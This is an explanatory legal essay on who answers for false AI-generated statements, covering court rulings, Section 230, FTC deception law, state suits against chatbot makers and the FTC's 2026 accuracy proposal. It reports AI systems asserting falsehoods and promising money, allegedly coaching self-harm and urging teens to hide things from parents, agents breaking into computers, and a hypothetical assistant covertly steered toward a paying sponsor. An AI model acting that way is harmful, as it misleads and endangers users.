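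*Campact v. XAI (Regional Court Hamburg)*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, explains that the judges applied the ordinary rules on false statements in the media. They found that xAI, which ran the account, had made the statement its own by publishing it there, even though a machine had composed the text. They saw no sign that users discount a post because a chatbot wrote it, and thought users might trust this one more because Grok had described its statements as based on facts. xAI had to prove that the claim was true but offered no evidence.

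The Hamburg case was easier than a dispute over a private chat would be because xAI posted the sentence publicly under its own product's name, much as a company's press office might. The order therefore gives little guidance on answers in private chats, and even less on whether a user who receives one could claim compensation. The order was also interim, and heise online's *LG Hamburg* noted that xAI could still contest it and that only a judgment in full proceedings could set a precedent.

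### The chatbot that promised 100,000 yuan

In June 2025 a user surnamed Liang asked an AI app about university admissions, and it gave wrong information about a university's campus. When Liang objected, the app repeated that the information was correct, promised to pay 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) if it was wrong, and suggested suing in the Hangzhou Internet Court, a Chinese court that specialises in online disputes. It acknowledged the error only after Liang supplied the university's official information. Liang sued the developer in that court for 9,999 yuan and lost. The ruling attracted wide attention in early 2026.

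Under Chinese law, a promise binds someone only if it expresses that person's intention to be bound. The judges held that an AI system has no legal personality and cannot form such an intention. They also declined to treat the promise as the company's, because the company had not used the chatbot to convey its own intentions or shown any wish to be bound by its output, and custom gave users no good reason to rely on a random offer of money. A shop that sets up a chatbot to explain its refund terms differs on nearly all of these points, so the ruling doesn't show that Air Canada would have won before the Hangzhou court.

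Liang also claimed compensation for the wrong information itself. The judges refused to apply the strict liability that Chinese law imposes for defective products. They classed the app as a service, reasoned that developers cannot sufficiently foresee or control individual answers, and worried that strict liability would hold back innovation. They applied the general rule in Article 1165 of the Civil Code, under which a person is liable for harm they cause through fault.

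They then said that a careful developer must strictly keep out content that Chinese law prohibits. It must also take reasonable steps to make answers accurate, but need not guarantee accuracy. It must tell users clearly that answers may be wrong and use customary industry methods to make answers more reliable. This developer had displayed such notices and used retrieval, which lets a model look up documents before it answers. Liang had also failed to show any actual loss, or that the wrong answer had changed any decision. Neither side appealed.

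Much of the difference between this ruling and the Munich judgment comes from the remedy, although the German judges also stressed the developer's influence over its system, while the Chinese judges stressed its lack of control over individual answers. Google had to stop repeating particular sentences, which a German court can order without finding fault. If the publishers had sought damages for lost sales, they would have had to show intent or negligence under the German Civil Code too, and would probably have pointed to the weeks after their letter in which the accusations stayed online. Chinese law might expect more of a developer that ignored a specific complaint, which was not Liang's situation. The real disagreement is over promises, and no German court has had to decide whether a general assistant's offer of money binds its developer.

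### Section 230 and generated text

In the United States, developers could try to rely on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996. It forbids courts to treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that "another information content provider" supplied. The statute defines an information content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. On an ordinary reading, a developer is at least partly responsible for creating the sentences its model composes, so the protection would not apply to them.

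One can also argue that a general assistant's answer is not its developer's own statement, because the user supplies the question, other people wrote the text the model learned from, and an assistant that searches the web works from other people's pages. American courts have protected automated editing of other people's text before. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), a man sued over a Google search result that placed his name directly after words about a case of indecency with a child, though he had no connection to the case. The federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit held that Section 230 protected Google, which had only shortened and reformatted text from another website.

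A false overview harms people much as that search result did, but its sentences are new. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), the Ninth Circuit held that a website loses its protection if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. When a model invents an accusation, no other person supplied the unlawful part. If the model accurately repeats a false accusation from a website, the developer has a much better case for protection. The Munich reasoning is likewise stronger for claims the model invents than for claims it repeats.

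Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested a similar answer during the Supreme Court's hearing in *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023), when he remarked that AI that generates content does more than select or digest it and would not be protected by Section 230. This was a comment from the bench, and the Court decided the case without interpreting the law. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, have also said that it was not meant for generated text.

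Shops and airlines could try a variation, arguing that the "other" provider was the company that built their chatbot's model. But they gave the chatbot its instructions and source material, so they would have to explain away their own part in the answer. The argument is also weak against a customer who relies on a promise. In *Barnes v. Yahoo* (2009), the Ninth Circuit allowed a claim that Yahoo had broken its promise to remove fake profiles, because such a claim enforces the company's own promise and does not treat it as a publisher.

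A developer can defeat a claim over its assistant's answer even without Section 230 immunity. The radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI because ChatGPT had told a journalist that Walters had been accused of embezzlement. In May 2025, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI under ordinary defamation law, partly because Walters had not shown that OpenAI was negligent or that he had been harmed, since the journalist had not believed the story.

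## How does the US ban on deceptive practices reach generated statements?

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in US commerce. It applies to most businesses that deal with consumers, and every state has its own consumer protection statute, often modelled on Section 5. Congress did not define "deceptive". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces Section 5, explained how it interprets the word in its 1983 *Policy Statement on Deception*, and courts have largely adopted that interpretation.

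### Deception and unfairness

To prove deception, the FTC must identify a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead a consumer who acts reasonably in the circumstances. If the company was addressing a particular group, such as children, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would react. The representation must also be material, meaning it is likely to affect what a consumer does or decides about a product or service.

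The FTC does not have to prove intent, as a federal appeals court confirmed in *FTC v. Bay Area Business Council* (2005). It also does not have to prove that the company was careless or that the statement fooled anyone. Deliberate design is central to the policy statement on AI accuracy that the FTC proposed in July 2026, but the agency does not have to prove it in an ordinary deception case. *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (Moriarty, 2026) examines the proposed policy.

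Federal Reserve guidance for bank examiners describes unfairness and deception as independent standards, so a practice can be unfair without being deceptive. To prove unfairness, a regulator must show that a practice has seriously harmed consumers or probably will, that they could not reasonably have avoided the harm, and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

The FTC cannot enforce Section 5 against banks or airlines. Bank regulators enforce it against banks. The Department of Transportation enforces a similar ban against airlines, so it would handle a US complaint like Jake Moffatt's.

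### The coat shop's refund promise

The shop whose chatbot invented a sixty-day refund right would probably have violated Section 5. The chatbot's answer is a representation, and the FTC's policy statement lists false oral or written representations among its examples of deceptive practices. The statement does not require that a person composed the words.

The representation must also be the shop's own, because Section 5 applies to the conduct of people and companies. US courts settled a similar question about salespeople in cases such as *Standard Distributors v. FTC* (1954), where a federal appeals court held a company responsible for its sales agents' false claims even though it had tried to prevent them. If software cannot be an agent, as Desai and Riedl argue, courts could not apply this rule directly to a chatbot, but the comparison between chatbots and sales assistants is as strong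 in US law as in German law.

The answer was likely to mislead because the shop's real terms gave no such right. A saved transcript and a copy of the terms would prove that without testimony from the customer.

The customer was also reasonable to believe the chatbot, because many shops give refunds and she asked an ordinary question in the place the shop provided for such questions. Under the 1983 policy statement, neither a correct returns page nor real terms shown at the checkout would necessarily protect the shop. Fine print often fails to correct a false claim, and a seller can break the law by using a falsehood to win a customer's attention even if she learns the truth before she pays. A customer who coaxed an 80% discount out of a chatbot would probably fail the reasonableness test, as she would under apparent authority.

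The last element, materiality, is the easiest to show. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, and a refund right affects whether people buy. The answer could be material even if the customer had asked after buying the coat, because she might have relied on it and worn a coat she could still have returned unworn. Because liability is strict, careful testing would be no defence.

Even so, the FTC would be unlikely to act against the shop over one wrong answer. The agency may bring a case only if doing so serves the public interest, and in *FTC v. Klesner* (1929) the Supreme Court threw out a case that it considered a private dispute between two shopkeepers. The FTC would have more reason to act if a chatbot gave the same wrong answer to hundreds of customers, which could happen with a common question such as one about refunds.

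Fault does matter when the FTC seeks money. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that the agency could not obtain refunds for consumers through its power to seek injunctions. To obtain them for a violation of Section 5 alone, the FTC must normally first win an order in its own proceedings, then persuade a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. As with deceit in English law, the outcome would probably depend on whether the shop had ignored complaints. A company that breaks an existing order faces penalties of more than $50,000 per violation. The coat buyer cannot sue under Section 5 herself, and would have to rely on her state's statute or on claims like those in Moffatt and in Hinojosa's theory.

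Unfairness would add little to the case against the shop, but it could be more useful against the developer of a general assistant. Dangerous advice about mixing medicines, for example, doesn't promote anything the developer sells, but releasing an assistant that gives such advice could still be unfair if it caused serious harm that users could not avoid. Users often can't detect a wrong medical answer, which helps the FTC. But the developer can point to the benefit of all the correct answers, and the FTC would have to show that the harm outweighed that benefit.

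### What companies claim about their AI

In practice the FTC has concentrated on what people at a company write about its AI. Lawyers call false claims about AI "AI washing". DoNotPay, for example, promoted its subscription service as "the world's first robot lawyer". According to the FTC's complaint of September 2024, the company never tested whether the service matched a human lawyer when it generated legal documents and advice, and employed no attorneys to check the quality of its legal features. In January 2025 the commissioners unanimously approved a final order that required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. The company may not advertise that the service performs like a real lawyer unless it has sufficient evidence.

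Workado sold a tool to detect whether a person or an AI had written a text, and advertised it as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that independent testing had found 53% accuracy on general-purpose content, little better than chance. Workado claimed it had built the detector on varied material such as blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but the FTC alleged that the model had been trained to classify only academic writing. The final order, issued in 2025, bars Workado from advertising the detector's accuracy without what the FTC calls competent and reliable evidence.

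The FTC brought its case over the advertised percentage, although every wrong verdict from that detector was also a false statement by an AI product and could have led to an honest student being accused of cheating. Workado can comply by deleting the number without changing the detector.

Evolv makes AI-powered security scanners for schools and stadiums. The FTC alleged in November 2024 that the company had made false claims about how well its scanners detect weapons and ignore harmless personal items. The proposed settlement barred unsupported claims and gave certain schools the option of cancelling their contracts, which usually ran for several years. Cera and Koppelman reported in *Schools Stick With Evolv After FTC Action* that the settlement included no fine and no admission of guilt. One school official they interviewed hoped to buy more scanners.

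The Air AI case comes closest to the coat shop's promise. According to the FTC, the company sold business coaching, licences and a "conversational AI" that it said could replace human customer service staff. In its August 2025 complaint, the FTC alleged that Air AI misled entrepreneurs about how much they would earn and falsely promised refunds or buy-backs. If a salesperson's invented refund guarantee is deceptive, a chatbot's probably is too.

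Air AI's settlement includes an $18 million judgment, but the FTC suspended most of it because the company and its owners could not pay. They must pay $50,000 and may no longer sell business opportunities. The FTC had also accused them of breaking its rules on telemarketing and business opportunities, which let it seek money more directly than Section 5 does.

### Statements made by an AI product

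No FTC order or Section 5 court judgment appears to concern a false statement that a generative system wrote for a customer. The closest precedents involve simpler software or different victims.

In 2014, the FTC settled with JDI Dating, a British company whose dating sites sent new members messages from computer-generated profiles. Members had to pay before they could reply. The company agreed to pay $616,165. Nobody suggested that the software was to blame. But JDI Dating intended to deceive people, unlike a shop whose chatbot hallucinates.

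The FTC's 2023 case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid concerned unintended errors by a facial recognition system, which wrongly identified shoppers as people the chain suspected of shoplifting. Employees then followed or confronted them. The FTC relied on unfairness, partly because Rite Aid had not tested the system's accuracy before using it, and banned the chain from using such systems for surveillance for five years. The false output went to Rite Aid's staff, so the case did not decide whether a false answer to a customer would be the company's own statement.

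Two other matters involved generative AI more directly. In a 2023 demand that the *Washington Post* published, the FTC asked OpenAI about complaints that ChatGPT had made false or disparaging statements about real people. In January 2025, the FTC referred a complaint about My AI, Snapchat's chatbot, to the Department of Justice, citing risks to young users, but it did not publish the complaint. Neither matter has led to a ruling that companies can follow. The FTC's order against Rytr, a writing tool that could produce fake reviews, might have given them some guidance, but the agency has set it aside. One reason was that the complaint did not allege that Rytr itself created deceptive marketing (Holland & Knight, 2026).

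The lack of cases has practical and political causes. Thousands of people see the same advertisement, and the FTC can prove its wording with a screenshot. Chatbot conversations are private and vary from one customer to the next, so an investigator must find a false answer and then show that it was common. An advertisement also comes from the company's own staff, so there is no dispute about whether the company made the statement. According to Mondaq's *The FTC Enters New Chapter in Its Approach to Artificial Intelligence*, published in March 2026, the agency had largely stopped bringing cases against AI companies over what their products can do, in line with the Trump administration's AI policy. The 1983 definition still covers a chatbot's false refund promise, but no company has yet tested that reading in court.

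### The state attorneys general

State enforcement has come closer to addressing generated statements. In September 2024, Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose system summarised patients' conditions for staff in at least four major Texas hospitals. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. The attorney general, Ken Paxton, found that this figure was probably inaccurate and might have deceived hospitals.

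Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty. It agreed that if it advertises such figures, it will explain what they mean and how it calculated them, or have an independent auditor check them. This is more useful than only banning unsupported claims, because a hallucination rate depends heavily on definitions. A company whose system makes one severe error in every hundred summaries can truthfully report a much lower rate by counting errors per sentence, and a lower one still by classifying few errors as severe. Like the FTC's cases, though, the settlement concerned the advertised rate and not any particular false summary.

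In December 2025, 42 attorneys general wrote to thirteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Anthropic and Character Technologies, about "sycophantic and delusional" outputs. They defined delusional outputs as those that were false or likely to mislead the user, which covers every hallucination a user might believe. They asked the companies to test models before release, allow independent audits and notify users who had received harmful outputs, and warned that inadequate safeguards could violate state law. The letter had no legal force, and its definition is broader than deception under Section 5 because it does not require that the falsehood affect a decision about a product.

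Most of the litigation that followed has concerned harm to children and vulnerable adults. Character Technologies runs Character.AI, a service on which people talk to chatbot characters. Some characters present themselves as psychologists, therapists and doctors, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). A character's claim to be a therapist resembles the false specialist titles in the Aesthetify case, but there is no real therapist behind it. Users also write many of the characters, so the company could argue that a user made the false claim, an argument Aesthetify could not make.

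Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies in 2024 after her teenage son died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of her claims proceed, including one under Florida's deceptive practices statute. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether the chatbot characters' statements were deceptive.

The same month, Kentucky became the first state to sue the company, accusing it of harming children and misleading families about the risks. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), the states allege that Character Technologies marketed the service as harmless entertainment although it knew the chatbots posed serious safety risks. Under that theory, a chatbot's words are evidence that the company's own advertising was false, so Kentucky does not have to persuade a court that the company itself spoke through the characters.

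Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Two days later, 40 attorneys general told the court that any sale should protect consumers, noting that a buyer could reverse the company's voluntary limits on minors' access. By 24 November, 42 attorneys general opposed the planned sale, which would include private chats from more than 21 million US accounts, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026). Bankruptcy does not normally stop a state's consumer protection suit, but it prevents the state from collecting a money judgment ahead of other creditors.

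Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists claims for deceptive practices, negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. The Florida Attorney General blames OpenAI's misrepresentations about ChatGPT for a series of harms, including the public humiliation of professionals, probably lawyers and others who relied on invented material. Here too, the state links the generated falsehoods to OpenAI's claims about its product.

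Florida's penalties require a willful violation, meaning that the company knew or should have known its conduct was deceptive or unfair. If each false answer counted as a separate violation, 500 of them could bring penalties of up to $5 million. That would give the state much more leverage over a careless company than the FTC has in a first Section 5 case.

Eight more states sued OpenAI separately on 14 October 2026. Iowa alleges that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to hurt themselves or others, according to *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026). Arizona alleges that the chatbot encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents. OpenAI responded that it had already built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them. Arkansas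 accuses the company of hiding safety risks and seeks a pause on testing advanced models and $10,000 per violation, according to *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety* (Stan, 2026).

Advice can be dangerous without being false, and much of what the states describe is closer to manipulation than to misinformation. The medical advice is an exception, and if a state proves that ChatGPT gave false medical answers, a court may have to decide whether those answers were themselves deceptive or only showed that OpenAI had overstated its product's safety. Public reports up to early December 2026 mention no judgment in any of these state suits. Meta's $18 billion settlement in August 2026 concerned children's safety on Facebook and Instagram, not statements by a chatbot.

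### Ferguson's remarks and the 2026 investigation

FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson opposed the original order against Rytr and has generally been sceptical of applying consumer law to AI before anyone has shown harm. His emphasis changed in 2026 after AI agents broke into other organisations' computers. At a Reuters event on 25 September, he criticised language that makes agents sound like people, which he saw as an attempt to shield companies from liability. In *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, Zweifel-Keegan quotes him as saying that "if someone tells a tool to do something, and the tool does it", nobody would ask what to do about the tool. Ferguson also said that this was not the time for new laws and that the FTC would enforce the ones it has.

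The comparison works best for an agent that carries out an instruction. Nobody told the shop's chatbot to invent a refund right, so the shop could argue that the chatbot acted outside its instructions. That argument is weak under Section 5, because the FTC need not show that anyone intended the false statement. However, Ferguson's remarks were about agents' actions and do not bind courts, and he did not say that every hallucination is a deceptive practice. He also stressed the value of audit trails, which record what an agent did and on whose instructions. For a customer chatbot, the equivalent is a log of its conversations, which would let the FTC find out how often a false answer appeared and when the company could first have noticed it.

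On 14 October 2026, the FTC sent civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena, to OpenAI and Anthropic. An FTC spokesperson confirmed that the agency was looking for possible consumer protection violations (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that each demand ran to more than 50 pages and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that on 26 October the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

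The reported scope does not include false answers to users, which the 2023 demand to OpenAI covered. The marketing materials could support a case like the one against DoNotPay if the companies overstated how safe or reliable their models were, and the privacy policies could support a case if the companies broke their promises about data. A demand for documents is not an accusation, and the FTC may find no violation.

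A separate FTC study deals more directly with generated statements. In September 2025 the agency ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies, to explain how their companion chatbots produce answers and how the companies monitor the effects on children. The FTC had not published its report by June 2026, when Ferguson said the study would also inform how the agency enforces the law against chatbots (Miller and Swift, 2026, *US FTC's study on chatbot industry could shape future legislation, Ferguson says*).

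## What would the FTC's 2026 proposal on AI accuracy punish, and does free-speech law allow it?

On 1 July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement against the "suppression of accuracy" in AI systems. It targets output steering, which means deliberately designing a model to pursue an undisclosed aim at the expense of accuracy. Most inaccurate answers would fall outside it. On this theory, a developer could violate Section 5 even if every specific claim in its advertisements were true.

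The proposal originated in Executive Order 14365, which President Trump signed in December 2025 and which calls for a single national policy on AI. The order directed the FTC to explain within 90 days when the federal ban on deception overrides state laws that make companies alter the "truthful outputs" of their models. The FTC took more than six months. Its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) appeared in the Federal Register on 7 July. The commissioners voted 2-0 to seek public comment until 31 July, and the statement was still a proposal at the end of August.

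Even a final version would not be legally binding, because a policy statement only describes how an agency reads the law and when it expects to enforce it. The FTC would still have to prove deception case by case.

### From slogans to deception

The FTC's argument starts with marketing by OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, from which it infers that developers promise, partly by implication, the best output that technology and resources allow. Sayyed (2026), who directed the FTC's policy planning office from 2018 to 2021, quotes the slogans the FTC relies on in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement*, including "Meet your thinking partner" and "truth-seeking AI companion".

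The FTC reasons that people who hear this promise expect a model to pursue the goals they set for it, and to be truthful unless they ask for something else, such as fiction. It adds that, more than 90% of the time, users accept AI answers without checking them. In a passage that the law firm Reed Smith quotes, the FTC concludes that companies that steer outputs toward "unexpected objectives" are likely to deceive users unless they adequately disclose the steering. The company's motive makes no difference to this conclusion.

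The FTC accepts that every assistant balances several aims, such as brevity, clarity and relevance, and that users expect this. It also exempts refusals to produce content that the First Amendment does not protect, and limits a developer sets for cybersecurity. In a footnote, it concedes that the exact line may be hard to draw.

According to the FTC's summary, reprinted in Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a company could cure the problem by making clear that it is putting other objectives ahead of those users requested or would expect. A sentence buried in the terms of service would not be enough, and the more surprising the objective, the more prominent and persistent the notice would have to be.

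### An ordinary false answer

If an assistant hallucinates the wrong boiling point for a solvent, the FTC's position is that the hallucination alone raises no concern under Section 5 or "any other law that the Commission enforces", because it comes from technical and resource limits and not from a decision to work against the user. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026), a developer could still get into trouble for misrepresenting how often its model hallucinates. Texas's settlement with Pieces Technologies over the company's advertised hallucination rate already rests on that idea.

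The attorneys general of twenty states and the District of Columbia objected to this exemption in a joint comment from the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (2026). They warned that developers may become able to prevent hallucinations, and that any remaining ones would then result from design choices. Work by Kalai and colleagues suggests this is already partly true, since developers tune their models for tests that reward guessing, and few users know about that choice. The FTC could call this tuning a way of steering models toward an undisclosed objective, but it appears to treat the resulting errors as a limit of the technology. As drafted, the proposal therefore puts little pressure on developers to make their models more truthful in the ordinary sense.

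The coat shop might try to use the exemption too, since its chatbot also hallucinated. But the proposal deals with companies that market AI systems, which the shop does not do. Its customer was misled about a refund, regardless of what she believed a language model is meant to do. Still, a lawyer for the shop would probably quote the phrase "any other law" to the FTC because it is so broad.

### A hidden commercial preference

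Suppose a user asks an assistant for the best heater for a small flat, and its developer has trained it to favour one manufacturer in return for payment. Most of the FTC's examples of steering are political, but its reasoning covers this case at least as well. The user wanted the heater that suited her, and she would want to know about the payment before buying. Investigators could prove the steering from contracts and training records without deciding which heater is best.

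A rule aimed only at false sentences would miss the deception if the model described the sponsored heater correctly but left out a better one. The FTC hardly needs a new legal theory to address this. In 2020 it settled with LendEDU, a website that compared financial products and claimed its rankings were objective while selling the higher positions to lenders.

### An undisclosed bias correction

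The third case is closest to what the White House had in mind. In this case, an employer uses an AI tool to rank job applicants. The developer finds that the tool ranks women lower than men, adjusts it, and does not tell the employer. The FTC suggests that a company might suppress accuracy in favour of "so-called 'equity'" to avoid liability under a state law, then hide the loss of accuracy from its customers.

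Whether correcting a tool's bias makes it less accurate depends on what the tool was getting wrong. The ACLU (2026), a civil liberties organisation, cites a LinkedIn algorithm that recommended men over women because men were more aggressive in looking for jobs, not because they were better qualified. Correcting that gives an employer who wants qualified applicants a more accurate ranking. The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* also disputes the FTC's assumption that removing bias makes a system less accurate.

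A correction can also leave the employer with a worse tool than it thought it was buying, if the original ranking predicted job performance equally well for men and women and the developer shifted the scores only to equalise the results. The FTC would then have a plausible case if it had test results from before and after the change. The attorneys general answer that customers expect products to comply with the law. That is a fair reply to the claim that any correction surprises customers, but a weaker one if the developer advertises a level of accuracy that the corrected tool no longer reaches.

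A real episode supports the FTC's concern. In February 2024 Google stopped its Gemini assistant from generating pictures of people after it produced images such as racially diverse German soldiers from the Second World War. Google had tuned the system to show a range of people but had not accounted for requests where that made no sense. ICLE, a research centre for law and economics, cites the incident as evidence that public criticism corrects such faults quickly. Public criticism worked in this case because anyone could see what was wrong with the pictures, but users of the assistant with the sponsored heater would see no sign of a fault.

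### Did the developers make the promise?

Many of the comments attack the first step in the FTC's argument. Fentonmiller (2026) complains in *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* that the FTC identifies no false advertisement and no deceived consumer. Sayyed makes the point in more detail. Under the FTC's own 1983 policy, vague boasts that nobody takes literally are "puffery", which is not deceptive, and "Meet your thinking partner" looks like a good example. As a federal appeals court explained in *Kraft v. FTC* (1992), when an implied claim is not reasonably clear from the advertisement itself, the FTC needs outside evidence, such as surveys, that consumers understand it that way. The 90% figure may be evidence that people rely on AI answers, but it doesn't show what they think the developers trained the models to do.

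The slogans also differ. Three digital rights groups, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF, point out in *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026) that xAI sells Grok as "unfiltered", while Anthropic sells Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure". Customers can choose between those promises, so it is odd to derive a single industry-wide promise from them.

ICLE adds that developers openly warn users about mistakes their systems can make. OpenAI states that accuracy "will never reach 100%". Anthropic tells consumers not to rely on outputs without independently confirming them, and Grok's terms advise users to do their own research. ICLE concludes that a reasonable consumer would not expect perfect accuracy or complete neutrality.

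This is a good answer to a claim that developers promise to be right, but the FTC's claim is that they promise to try. A warning about errors does not disclose that a manufacturer has paid for a recommendation. The terms of service therefore help developers in the boiling point case, which the FTC exempts anyway, but do little for them in the heater case.

### No neutral model to go back to

The word "accuracy" is also hard to apply to language models. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF explain that, in the strictest technical sense, an accurate language model is one that matches the statistical patterns of its training text. Such a model is often useless as an assistant until developers choose which answers to reward in post-training, so there is no unsteered version of a useful assistant to serve as a baseline. A single fact in an answer may be right or wrong, but marriage advice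 or a persuasive essay has no correct version against which an agency could measure distortion.

Sayyed would confine the policy to things investigators can check, such as whether a system followed a stated constraint or consulted the sources it was supposed to. The policy would probably still cover the hidden payment for the heater, because the developer left that fact out, but it would not cover most disputes about a model's political slant.

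Sayyed also objects that the FTC treats similar conduct differently. An undisclosed safety rule that blocks a user's request steers her away from her goal just as much as an undisclosed view about equity that shapes her answer does. The FTC exempts some of these safety rules but condemns answers that reflect such views, without evidence that consumers expect one and not the other. Some difference in expectations is plausible, since refusals are usually visible and a slant in an answer is not, but the FTC would have to show it.

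### Colorado's law and preemption

The FTC singles out Colorado, which passed a law in 2024 requiring companies to take reasonable care against discrimination by AI systems that help make important decisions, such as hiring and lending. The legislature repealed that law and enacted an amended version, Senate Bill 26-189, in May 2026, seven weeks before the FTC's proposal. The FTC claims that Colorado's law "appears to coerce" companies into altering their models' output to serve the state's ideology.

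The FTC Act does not expressly override state law, so the FTC relies on implied preemption, under which a state law gives way if it conflicts with a federal one. The FTC argues that a state law requiring a company to deceive its customers would obviously conflict with Section 5. That may be true, but the FTC has not pointed to a state law that requires deception.

Courts find a conflict if a company cannot obey both the federal and the state law, or if the state law obstructs what Congress wanted to achieve. The FTC's own view that disclosure removes deception undermines its argument for a conflict, because a developer can correct a bias as Colorado demands and tell its customers that it has done so. Sayyed makes this point. ICLE agrees with the FTC that one national policy might be better than many state ones, but it knows of no state AI law that makes it impossible to comply with Section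 5.

The proposal is also procedurally weak. Under *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), courts give little weight to an agency's opinion that federal law overrides state law, especially if the agency has not gone through formal rulemaking. Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), they interpret federal statutes without deferring to agencies. Obeying a state law is still no defence if a company also breaks a federal one, but that is a much smaller point, and Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF do not dispute it.

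The passage could still have an effect without reaching a court. EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) argues that the passage threatens companies with enforcement for complying with state laws. A cautious company might respond by correcting less bias, though disclosing the correction would usually be cheaper.

### Are generated answers protected speech?

How much the First Amendment protects speech depends on the kind of speech. Commercial speech, which proposes a transaction, gets less protection than other speech, and none if it is misleading. The government may also require sellers to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about what they offer. If a law restricts other speech because of its content, the government must usually show that the restriction is the narrowest way to achieve a compelling goal, and it rarely succeeds.

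A false statement does not lose First Amendment protection merely because it is false. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down the law used to prosecute a local water board member who had lied at a public meeting about receiving the Medal of Honor. Four justices applied the strictest test, and two more agreed with the result under a milder one. The four said the government may still punish lies told to obtain money or something else of value. An agency therefore could not fine a developer simply because its assistant gave the wrong date for a battle, at least if the assistant's answers count as speech.

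*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) is the main authority for treating a developer's design choices as speech. Florida and Texas had restricted how social media platforms could remove or demote posts. The Supreme Court sent both cases back to the lower courts, but explained that platforms make protected editorial choices when they compile a feed, and that the government may not correct a balance of opinions it dislikes. The ACLU sees the same kind of choice in the document that sets out how ChatGPT should behave, for example by answering factual questions from reliable sources. It argues that some of the FTC's proposal is the kind of rebalancing that *Moody* forbids.

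The comparison has limits, because a feed consists of posts that people wrote. Justice Amy Coney Barrett noted in a separate opinion that if a company leaves decisions to a large language model, it is unclear whether a human has made an expressive choice. On that view, protection should be strongest for outputs that a developer deliberately shaped and weakest for hallucinations, which nobody chose. The FTC's proposal would instead punish deliberate shaping and exempt hallucinations.

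Developers who rely on editorial choice also take a risk in other lawsuits. If a customer who lost money sues, a company that has defended its model's answers as its own expression will find it harder to argue that they were not its words.

The 2025 ruling in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the case over the death of Megan Garcia's son, left open whether a chatbot's output is speech. Character Technologies asked the judge to dismiss the claims on free-speech grounds. Judge Anne Conway let the company invoke its users' right to receive speech, but she was not prepared at that early stage to hold that its chatbots' output was speech. She found that the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model should qualify. This was one trial judge's preliminary view, and no appeals court reviewed it because the parties settled. ICLE relies on older trial court decisions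 that protected search results, such as *Zhang v. Baidu* (2014), which rejected a lawsuit accusing a Chinese search engine of suppressing pro-democracy material.

Courts will probably eventually protect most answers from general assistants, if only for the sake of their readers. A law against chatbots that criticise the president would restrict what citizens may learn, whoever or whatever wrote the criticism. That reasoning does not depend on a developer's editorial choices, so it applies to accidental errors as well as deliberate slants.

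### False claims made in selling a product

Defenders of the FTC's proposal can reply persuasively that a company lies about its product when it sells an assistant as impartial but secretly makes it partial. The government can punish that lie whether or not the assistant's answers are speech, because fraud has never had ordinary free-speech protection. The Supreme Court repeated this in March 2026 in *Chiles v. Salazar*. The answers are only evidence that the sales claim was false, much as wrong verdicts from Workado's detector showed that its advertised accuracy was wrong.

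Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF ask readers to imagine an agency that accused newspapers of deception for putting ideology ahead of accuracy, and ordered them to change their editing or print a prominent notice. Most Americans would indeed be appalled. But if a newspaper advertised its restaurant reviews as independent and sold them to the restaurants, few people would object to a deception case. The promise in the second example is more specific, and people can check whether the newspaper broke it.

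The FTC's proposal goes beyond the second example because it does not depend on a specific promise. According to the ACLU, the FTC wants disclosures strong enough to change expectations that rest partly on the "inherent value proposition" of AI systems as tools for solving problems. A company could withdraw a misleading slogan, but it would have to redesign the model or publish the disclosure if the promise came from offering an assistant at all.

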